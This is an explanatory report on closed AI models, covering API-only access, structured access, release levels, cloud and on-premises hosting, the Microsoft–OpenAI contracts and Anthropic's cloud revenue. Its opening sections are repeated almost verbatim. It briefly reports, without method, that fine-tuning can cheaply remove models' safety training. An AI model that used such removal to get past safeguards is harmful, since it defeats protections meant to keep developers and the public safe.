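# Closed AI models on partner clouds and customer premises

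## What is a closed model, and what is API-only access meant to prevent?

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The best-known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. In the early 2020s, outsiders could use these models almost only by sending requests to a service the developer ran. This is called API-only access, after the application programming interface (API) the requests pass through. Cloud companies now run some closed models on their own systems, some organisations keep a closed model on a machine in their own building, and a few customers hold the weights themselves under a contract.

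### Weights, inference and the path of a request

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, defines as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Strictly, weights are only one kind of parameter, but in debates about access people use "weights" to mean the whole file. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can copy the model, run it to produce outputs (inference), or train it further on new data to adapt it to some purpose (fine-tuning).

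People can use a model without having a copy of its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and relies on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI made available through an API in 2020. If a pupil types a question about triangles, the chatbot's code adds it to the end of a fixed template containing three sample questions with answers. Two are about mathematics, and the third is about the 1996 US presidential election and is answered with a polite refusal. The chatbot sends the whole text to OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can check which account sent it, count it against a quota and look at its contents. The model computes a likely continuation of the text, which should be an answer in the style of the samples, and the server sends this back to the chatbot without giving the pupil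 or the company behind the chatbot access to the weights.

API-only access restricts customers by making an API the only way they can use a model. An API alone does not protect a model, since anyone who has the weights can set one up. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI does not serve them through its own API, but customers can run them on their own infrastructure or rent them from other hosting companies, which typically offer an API.

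The public can download the weights of an open-weight model but not those of a closed-weight model. Open source is a stricter label. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also covers essential components such as the code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use, change and share the model for any purpose, though experts still disagree about which components are required. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that a developer can open or restrict each component separately, for example by publishing the code that runs a model while keeping the weights private. A model whose weights go to a few paying customers under contract is still closed, because the public cannot download them.

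### From GPT-2 to structured access

The safety argument for API-only access grew out of two releases by OpenAI. In 2019 the company worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months while it studied the effects with outside partners. OpenAI later told the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, that it had seen no significant misuse and had therefore published the full weights. GPT-3, a year later, was much more capable, and this time OpenAI released the model through an API, which was also the company's first product.

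Shevlane treated that API as an early case of "structured access", meaning a controlled interaction between a model and its user. The argument starts from the difficulty of releasing software only in part. A file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and pass on, and a tool. Someone can disclose a few ordinary facts and hold back the rest, but users of a tool either know too little to run it or know enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People who found a substitute for that code online had the full chatbot, while others could not generate any replies. The first recipients of a file can also pass it on, and the publisher cannot take it back.

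Lending out the tool avoids this problem because the developer can limit what users do with it. This requires use controls, which determine who may do what with the model. Some are built into the model or the filters around it, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. The developer also needs to control modification and reproduction, because use controls do little if a user can retrain the model to remove them.

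Shevlane thought all this worked best with a model on hardware "not in the possession of the users". Doing the same on a customer's own computer was "an uphill struggle", even though researchers had already proposed encrypting the weights and keeping the key on trusted hardware. Shevlane was judging the methods of early 2022, and the hardware has improved since. Shevlane also says little about hosts other than the developer, apart from suggesting that laboratories too small to run their own service could place their models with a central hub, whose experts would decide who gets access to what. Today's cloud model catalogues somewhat resemble that hub, except that the companies running them also profit from the models' use.

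A year later API access got its place on a longer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney;
- cloud or API access, as with GPT-3;
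- downloadable, where the public gets the model but not every component behind it;
- fully open, where the developer publishes everything, training data included.

Some models are still at the closed end of the scale. Axios reported in August, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than the best one it sold, and did not plan to release it.

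The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less control the developer has over what they do. Solaiman notes that an API provider can track users and limit how much they generate, whereas the publisher of a download can do neither. Solaiman also cautions that attackers can do some damage to a system they can only query, and that restricting a download to approved people is unreliable because researchers share files, though it still puts up a barrier. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up, adds that releasing a model is different from giving people access to it, since access also takes resources and a usable system. A closed model with a good API may well reach more people than an open one that few can afford to run.

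### The reasons developers give now

Developers still make similar arguments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the published models to get past their refusals, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

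The technical part of this argument seems well supported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of open-weight models. Another experiment it lists did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. So an API keeps safeguards in place only to the extent that the developer limits what customers can do through it.

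It is harder to tell whether safety is the main motive. Companies also make money by selling access to their models, and Shevlane noted that OpenAI's choice for GPT-3 was partly commercial. Companies' actions are a slightly better guide to their motives than their statements. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker would, and its safety advisers concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. A company worried about safety would run such a test. But AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observes that the model was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later and kept closed. A company protecting its sales would also have released the weaker model and kept the stronger one closed.

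Companies' positions on open weights do not always match what they sell. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, after first abstaining, signed a letter from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in favour of open weights, while Anthropic declined. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the counterexample of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

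Critics of closed models worry mostly about power. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls. Shevlane's answer to this objection is that open release does not distribute the power to set common rules, because it lets each person use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Shevlane also argued that the weak do not always gain most from a tool everybody can have, since an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. I find the point about common rules persuasive, but it depends on governments or independent bodies taking part in decisions about access, as Shevlane proposed, because otherwise the developer decides alone.

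## What is a closed model, and what is API-only access meant to prevent?

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The best-known closed models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. In the early 2020s, outsiders could use these models almost only by sending requests to a service that the developer ran. This is called API-only access, after the application programming interface (API) that carries the requests. Cloud companies now run some closed models on their own systems, some organisations keep a closed model on a machine in their own building, and a few customers hold the weights themselves under a contract.

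### Weights, inference and the path of a request

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, defines parameters as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Strictly, weights are only one kind of parameter, but in debates about access people use "weights" to mean the whole file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. Running the model to produce an output is called inference, and training it further on new data to adapt it to some purpose is called fine-tuning.

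A user can get a model's output without holding its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and relies on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI put behind an API in 2020. Suppose a pupil types a question about triangles. The chatbot's code adds it to the end of a fixed template containing three sample questions with answers. Two are about mathematics, and the third is about the 1996 US presidential election and is answered with a polite refusal. The chatbot sends the whole text to OpenAI's service, where OpenAI can check which account sent it, count it against a quota and look at what it contains. The model computes a likely continuation of the text, which should be an answer in the style of the samples. The server returns only this continuation to the chatbot, so neither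 the pupil nor the company behind the chatbot receives the weights.

API-only access restricts customers by making an API their only way to use a model. An API alone does not protect anything, since anyone who has a model's weights can set one up. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI does not serve them through its own API, but customers can run them on their own infrastructure or use them through other hosting companies.

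A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights and closed-weight if not, so a model whose weights go to a few paying customers under contract is still closed. Open source is a stricter label. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also covers essential components such as the code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use, change and share the model for any purpose, though experts disagree about which components are required. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that a developer can open or restrict each component separately, for example by publishing the code that runs a model while keeping the weights private.

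### From GPT-2 to structured access

The safety argument for API-only access grew out of two releases by OpenAI. In 2019 the company worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months while it studied the effects with outside partners. OpenAI later told the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, that it had published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. GPT-3, released in 2020, was much more capable, and OpenAI offered it through an API, the company's first product.

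Shevlane treated that API as an early case of "structured access", meaning a controlled interaction between a model and its user. The argument is that software is difficult to publish selectively. A file of weights is both information that people can inspect and a tool that they can run. Someone can disclose a few facts and hold back the rest, but users of a tool either know too little to run it or know enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so only people who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot. The first recipients of a file can also pass it on, and the publisher cannot take it back.

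API-only access lets customers use a model without receiving a copy of it, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer needs use controls, which limit who can use the model and how. Some are built into the model or the filters around it, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because use controls do little if a user can retrain the model to remove them.

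Shevlane thought all this worked best with a model on hardware "not in the possession of the users". Doing the same on a customer's own computer was "an uphill struggle", even though researchers had already proposed encrypting the weights and keeping the key on trusted hardware. Shevlane was judging the methods of early 2022, and says little about hosts other than the developer, except to suggest that laboratories too small to run their own service could place their models with a central hub, whose experts would decide who gets access to what. Today's cloud model catalogues somewhat resemble that hub, but the companies running them also profit from the models' use.

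A year later API access got its place on a longer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney;
- cloud or API access, as with GPT-3;
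- downloadable, where the public gets the model but not every component behind it;
- fully open, where the developer publishes everything, training data included.

The closed end of the scale is still in use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that was apparently more powerful than its top model at the time.

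The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less control the developer has over what they do. Solaiman notes that an API provider can track users and limit how much they generate, whereas misuse of a downloaded model is difficult to trace. Solaiman also warns that attackers can do some damage even to a system they can only query, and that limiting downloads to approved people is unreliable because researchers share files with each other, though it still creates a barrier. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up, adds that releasing a model doesn't by itself give people access to it, which also takes resources and a usable system. A closed model with a good API may well reach more people than an open one that few can afford to run.

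### The reasons developers give now

Developers still argue along these lines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the published models to bypass their refusals, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

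The technical part of this seems well supported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of open-weight models, and one in which they did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. So an API keeps safeguards in place only as far as the developer limits what customers can do through it.

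It is harder to tell whether safety is the main motive. Companies also make money by selling access to their models, and Shevlane noted that OpenAI's choice for GPT-3 was partly commercial. The companies' actions are slightly better evidence than their statements. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker would, and its safety advisers concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. A company worried about safety would run such a test. But AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observes that the model was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later and kept closed. A company protecting its sales would also have released the weaker model and kept the stronger one closed.

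Companies' positions on open weights do not always match what they sell. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, after first abstaining, signed a letter from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in favour of open weights. Anthropic declined to sign. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

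Critics of closed models worry mostly about power. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls. Shevlane's answer to this kind of objection is that open release lets each person use a model as they like but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, so it does not distribute the power to set common rules. Less powerful people also don't always gain the most from a tool that everyone can have. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. But this answer depends on governments or independent bodies taking part in decisions about access, as Shevlane proposed, because otherwise the developer decides alone.

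### Five purposes

Five separate aims run through these arguments.

1. The weights stay secret. No outsider gets a copy of the file, whether by gift, leak or theft. Secrecy does not rule out imitation, because a rival can train a "student" model on the outputs of a closed one, a technique known as distillation. Amodei's Anthropic statement says that distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
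2. The developer decides who may use the model. It can refuse a customer, reserve some abilities for people it has vetted, or close an account. Users can undermine this by sharing passwords.
3. The developer can see the use. Shevlane reports that OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). Such rules have force only if somebody can notice, say, that the mathematics chatbot has started answering everything.
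4. Nobody else can retrain the safeguards away. A user without a copy has nothing to fine-tune, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.
5. The developer can change or withdraw the model. It can tighten a rule, correct a fault or switch the model off for everyone. Solaiman recalls that Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days, after people pointed out that it could generate disinformation.

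A developer can have some of these without the others. If the weights are encrypted on a customer's machine with no outside connection, they may stay secret, but the developer can't see how the model is used. If a cloud company screens customers and watches for abuse, it provides the oversight instead of the developer. Even on its own service, a developer may agree to zero data retention, which means it doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering, and so it sees less of how the model is used.

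### Rented servers

Most developers have rented the servers that host their models, although Solaiman describes hosted access as developers running a model "on their own servers" and most accounts of API-only access use similar words. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* mentions that OpenAI long ran on Microsoft's machines. Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In August 2026 OpenAI leased another campus, of 10 gigawatts, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* describes this as a preference for leasing over owning.

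Anthropic is in much the same position. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's stock market prospectus that it gets its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic's own software distributes the work over their chips. Anthropic also announces in the prospectus data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Google, which has its own data centres and designs its own chips, is the main exception among the large sellers of closed models.

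Hardware ownership is a poor test of whether a developer controls its model, because a developer on rented machines can still install the software, hold the passwords and decide which requests get an answer. The hardware's owner can learn about the developer's business, though. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its suppliers, who are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into how its business runs.

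### Four arrangements

A better test is who runs the inference and who has a usable copy of the weights. It separates four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who has the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-operated hosting | The developer, on hardware it owns or rents | The developer | Claude through Anthropic's own API |
| Partner-operated hosting | A cloud company, on its own systems, to which the developer has no access | The developer and the cloud company | Claude in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of models |
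| Sealed on-premises deployment | The customer, on a machine at its own site | The developer; the customer's machine holds a copy that the customer cannot read | Gemini on customers' machines |
| Licensed self-hosting | The customer, on hardware of its choice | The developer and the customer | Models that the French company Mistral licenses to businesses |

A cloud company can sell a model that the model's developer still runs, so knowing who bills the customer is not enough to tell which arrangement applies. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places where software developers can get Claude.

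Sealed deployment depends on confidential computing, hardware that keeps data and code encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. It is usually combined with attestation, a signed proof from the hardware that the machine is running exactly the approved software. Sealed deployment is hard to place on Solaiman's scale because the customer has the file, as with a download, but can do little more with it than an API would allow.

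With licensed self-hosting, the customer can read the weights, and only a contract forbids passing them on. Solaiman considered licences hard to enforce once a model is on other people's computers, because the owner cannot fully monitor what they do with it and going to court takes time and money.

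## How did closed models come to run on other companies' computers, and how far have they spread?

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020. That September Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to the model, which let it build GPT-3 into its own products. OpenAI told developers that its API would carry on as before, and the public could only query GPT-3 through it. Microsoft was also OpenAI's investor and supplied its computing power. Amazon and Google later did both for Anthropic.

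### From one licence to three clouds

Microsoft used the licence to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure, through the Azure OpenAI Service. It opened the service to invited customers in November 2021 and put it on general sale in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. For the next three years, cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's newest models bought them from Microsoft rather than Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

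Amazon sold Claude instead. It announced its Bedrock catalogue in April 2023 and opened it to all customers that September, the same week it announced its first investment in Anthropic. By March 2024 Google, which had also invested in Anthropic, was selling Claude 3 models through its own catalogue, Vertex AI, alongside Gemini, their direct competitor.

Google went further than any other large developer. In April 2025 it announced that customers would be able to run Gemini on their own premises, even on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described this as a first for a proprietary frontier model and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support it for their latest models. In its press release, Google promised its "most capable models" without naming one, but it mentioned a context window (the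 amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, which matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the month before. The air-gapped version went on general sale that August.

Microsoft, meanwhile, began to sell models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Claude was available in Microsoft's office software by October 2025. On 18 November, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Claude joined Microsoft's Foundry catalogue at the same time, so all three of the largest American clouds now sold it.

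OpenAI's models took longer to reach a second cloud. On 28 April 2026, Amazon offered GPT-5.4 on Bedrock in preview, with GPT-5.5 to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. OpenAI and Microsoft had rewritten their contract the day before.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI contracts

OpenAI published a summary of each contract rather than the text, so the finer points are partly a matter of interpretation.

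In the contract of 28 October 2025, as OpenAI (2025) summarised it, Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before this contract, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration, which could have ended or changed its rights.

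The summary also specifies that model architecture, model weights, inference code and fine-tuning code do not count as research, and that "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights". Models that OpenAI intends only for internal deployment or research do count. Microsoft therefore has a right to the weights of the models OpenAI sells, apparently for as long as the main licence lasts. A company that only resold access would not need this right. It is the clearest public evidence that a second company may hold the weights of a leading American model and use them for its own purposes, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft holds a copy of any particular model.

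The terms for internal models are less clear. Nolan took them to mean that Microsoft gets neither the weights nor the core architecture of any model classed as research. Read literally, however, the summary gives Microsoft rights to research until 2030 or AGI and lists internal models as an example of research, so Microsoft could have rights to them for that shorter period. On both readings, the licence through 2032 excludes internal models. The difference matters because a developer's most capable model may be one it has chosen not to sell. A model's category also depends on what OpenAI intends to do with it, so the category could presumably change when OpenAI decides to release the model.

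The October contract only slightly loosened Microsoft's control over sales. OpenAI's API products stayed exclusive to Azure, except that US national security customers could now use the API on any cloud. Products other than the API could run anywhere. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had already been struggling to meet this exclusivity and had traded it for long-term access to the technology.

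API exclusivity lasted another six months. Under the contract as amended on 27 April 2026, according to OpenAI's (2026) summary, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap, whether or not it reaches AGI. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) put that percentage at a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

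OpenAI did not mention weights or internal models in April. It called the new contract an amendment, so the October division presumably still stands. The end of exclusivity also lets OpenAI license the same models to other companies.

### Capacity, money and customers

A shortage of computing power pushed the developers towards several clouds at once. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company with enough capacity under long contracts would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything. Either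 company can cancel those agreements at 90 days' notice from early 2027. When a cloud company runs a model itself, it also has to find the chips for the customers it serves, so the developer doesn't have to.

The clouds pay for some of this demand themselves, by investing in the developers that rent from them. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 describes these investments in unusual detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts Amazon's total investment at $18 billion by the end of June 2026, with another $15 billion available. Amazon releases the rest in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and may provide up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to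 conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies.

Anthropic has in turn committed to buy computing capacity from its investors. The minimums in its amended filing are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. The reselling of Claude is also tied to the lending. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older interest-free loans, and Zinner explains that Amazon can choose to recover that money at maturity by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

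None of this gives the clouds much formal say over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the percentages of stock the two companies are expected to hold after the share sale. The clouds' influence is more practical, because Anthropic could not easily leave a company that supplies its chips, owns a seventh of its stock and brings in a large part of its sales.

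Those sales depend on where customers already keep their data and spend their budgets. Large companies often sign contracts that commit them to spend a minimum amount with one cloud over several years in return for a discount, and a model bought through that cloud's catalogue can count towards the minimum. The purchase then needs no new supplier and little new budget. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told Bloomberg Television that customers had asked for OpenAI's models "for a really long time". Axios wrote that OpenAI was betting it could win more business by selling through whichever cloud a company already used, which for many was Amazon's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support* (2026) says that OpenAI's models on Bedrock also work with the same account controls, logs and cost reports as every other model there.

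Data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a particular country or region, also favour the clouds, because the clouds have data centres in many places. Since August 2026 Amazon has let Bedrock customers choose whether their requests to OpenAI's models may go to any region or must stay within one geography, such as the United States. The unrestricted option costs less. Some organisations can't send their data to an outside cloud at all. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that these organisations had been building on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and were "kind of out of luck" if they wanted a frontier model with a vendor's guardrails and liability protection. He did not expect most business use of generative AI to run on premises in the long term, so the on-premises market is probably small, with a few demanding customers.

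### What each cloud offers in December 2026

Claude is the most widely distributed of the three leading closed model families, and Gemini is the only one with a general on-premises offer. The table shows the main places each family is available besides its developer's own API.

| Family | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Customer premises | Current flagship or older version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
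| Claude | Yes, in Bedrock | Yes, in Foundry | Yes | No general offer known | Flagship is Claude Fable 5.2; its presence on each cloud is unconfirmed |
| GPT | Yes, since April 2026 | Yes, with a right to new products first | None known; Google was studying a deal in April 2026 | No general offer known | Flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra; the newest version confirmed on Bedrock is GPT-5.6, from August |
| Gemini | None known | None known | Yes, on Google's own cloud | Yes, since 2025 | Flagship is Gemini 4; the version on customers' machines is unconfirmed |

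The first five columns are fairly reliable, since the Claude entries match Sacra's list and the two OpenAI entries are based on announcements by the companies involved. The last column is much less reliable because cloud catalogues change every few weeks and a new model may reach one cloud months before another. Under the April contract, Azure should usually receive OpenAI's newest model first. But Amazon had three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) by 17 August, less than four months after it began selling OpenAI's models, so it does not seem to be getting only old ones.

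A model on a customer's own machine is more likely to be out of date, since somebody has to bring each new version there. Google promised its "most capable models" in 2025, but a particular customer may be running an older version now.

### How much business passes through the clouds

Anthropic is the only one of the three developers with a public figure for the share of its revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces. That share was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language article, gives the shares for earlier years from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives total revenue for each period, so the shares can be converted to dollars.

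| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

The share grew quickly until 2025 and then almost stopped growing, while the amount of money more than tripled over a period half as long. Direct sales must therefore have grown about as fast. The periods are not perfectly comparable, because the 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google, and Microsoft started selling Claude in its cloud catalogue late that year.

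Accounting also affects the share. Anthropic counts the full amount a customer pays through a cloud as revenue and records the cloud's cut as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google received about $351 million in 2025, or roughly 16 cents of each dollar of these sales. Excluding the clouds' cut, the share for 2025 would be about 43 percent instead of 47. OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says accounting rules require the method because it sets the price and provides the service.

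Revenue is only a rough measure of use. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use Claude, while business customers mostly pay by volume, so a dollar of revenue may correspond to very different amounts of text. A sale through a marketplace also doesn't show whose staff ran the model, so partners do not necessarily run 48 percent of Claude's inference.

The figure is better evidence of how much Anthropic depends on its partners. At the end of 2025 customers owed it $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 percent of that on its behalf, up from 42 percent a year earlier. According to 龙, Anthropic also warned in the draft prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude.

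No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, so they don't measure what customers buy on Azure.

### Four ways to count the spread

How far closed models have spread depends on whether one counts customers or the parties that hold the weights, because a developer can have a huge number of customers and still share its weights with almost nobody.

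The smallest measure of spread is the number of organisations that can read a model's weights. For OpenAI's models, these include OpenAI and, by contract, Microsoft. They may also include Amazon, depending on who runs the models on Bedrock, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose Venado supercomputer runs an OpenAI model. For Claude, they include Anthropic and probably at least one cloud company. Google has the weights of Gemini, and Apple, which bases some of its own models on Gemini, may have some of them too. A reasonable guess is two to five organisations for each model family, but no developer publishes a list. The summary of the Microsoft–OpenAI contract is unusual in mentioning weights at all. Anthropic attached 33 documents to its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements, a chip lease and employee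 share plans among them, but apparently no contract under which a cloud hosts or resells Claude. Large parts of the attached commercial agreements are blacked out.

More organisations operate machines that hold the weights. Such an organisation may have no right to read the weights and may never try, but it has staff in the building and often controls the equipment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) names six companies from which Anthropic has committed to buy computing: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. Akamai belongs on the list too, because it has disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, could not find Akamai's name in Anthropic's amended prospectus.

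Anthropic alone has at least seven suppliers, and perhaps several more. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. Some suppliers may not hold copies of Anthropic's models, because some of the contracted capacity does not exist yet and Anthropic may use some sites only for research.

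Gemini on premises is the main product sold as a sealed copy, and nobody outside Google can say how many customers have one. The customers most likely to want it, such as intelligence agencies and banks, are unlikely to advertise it. One customer may also run several machines, so there could be many more copies than customers.

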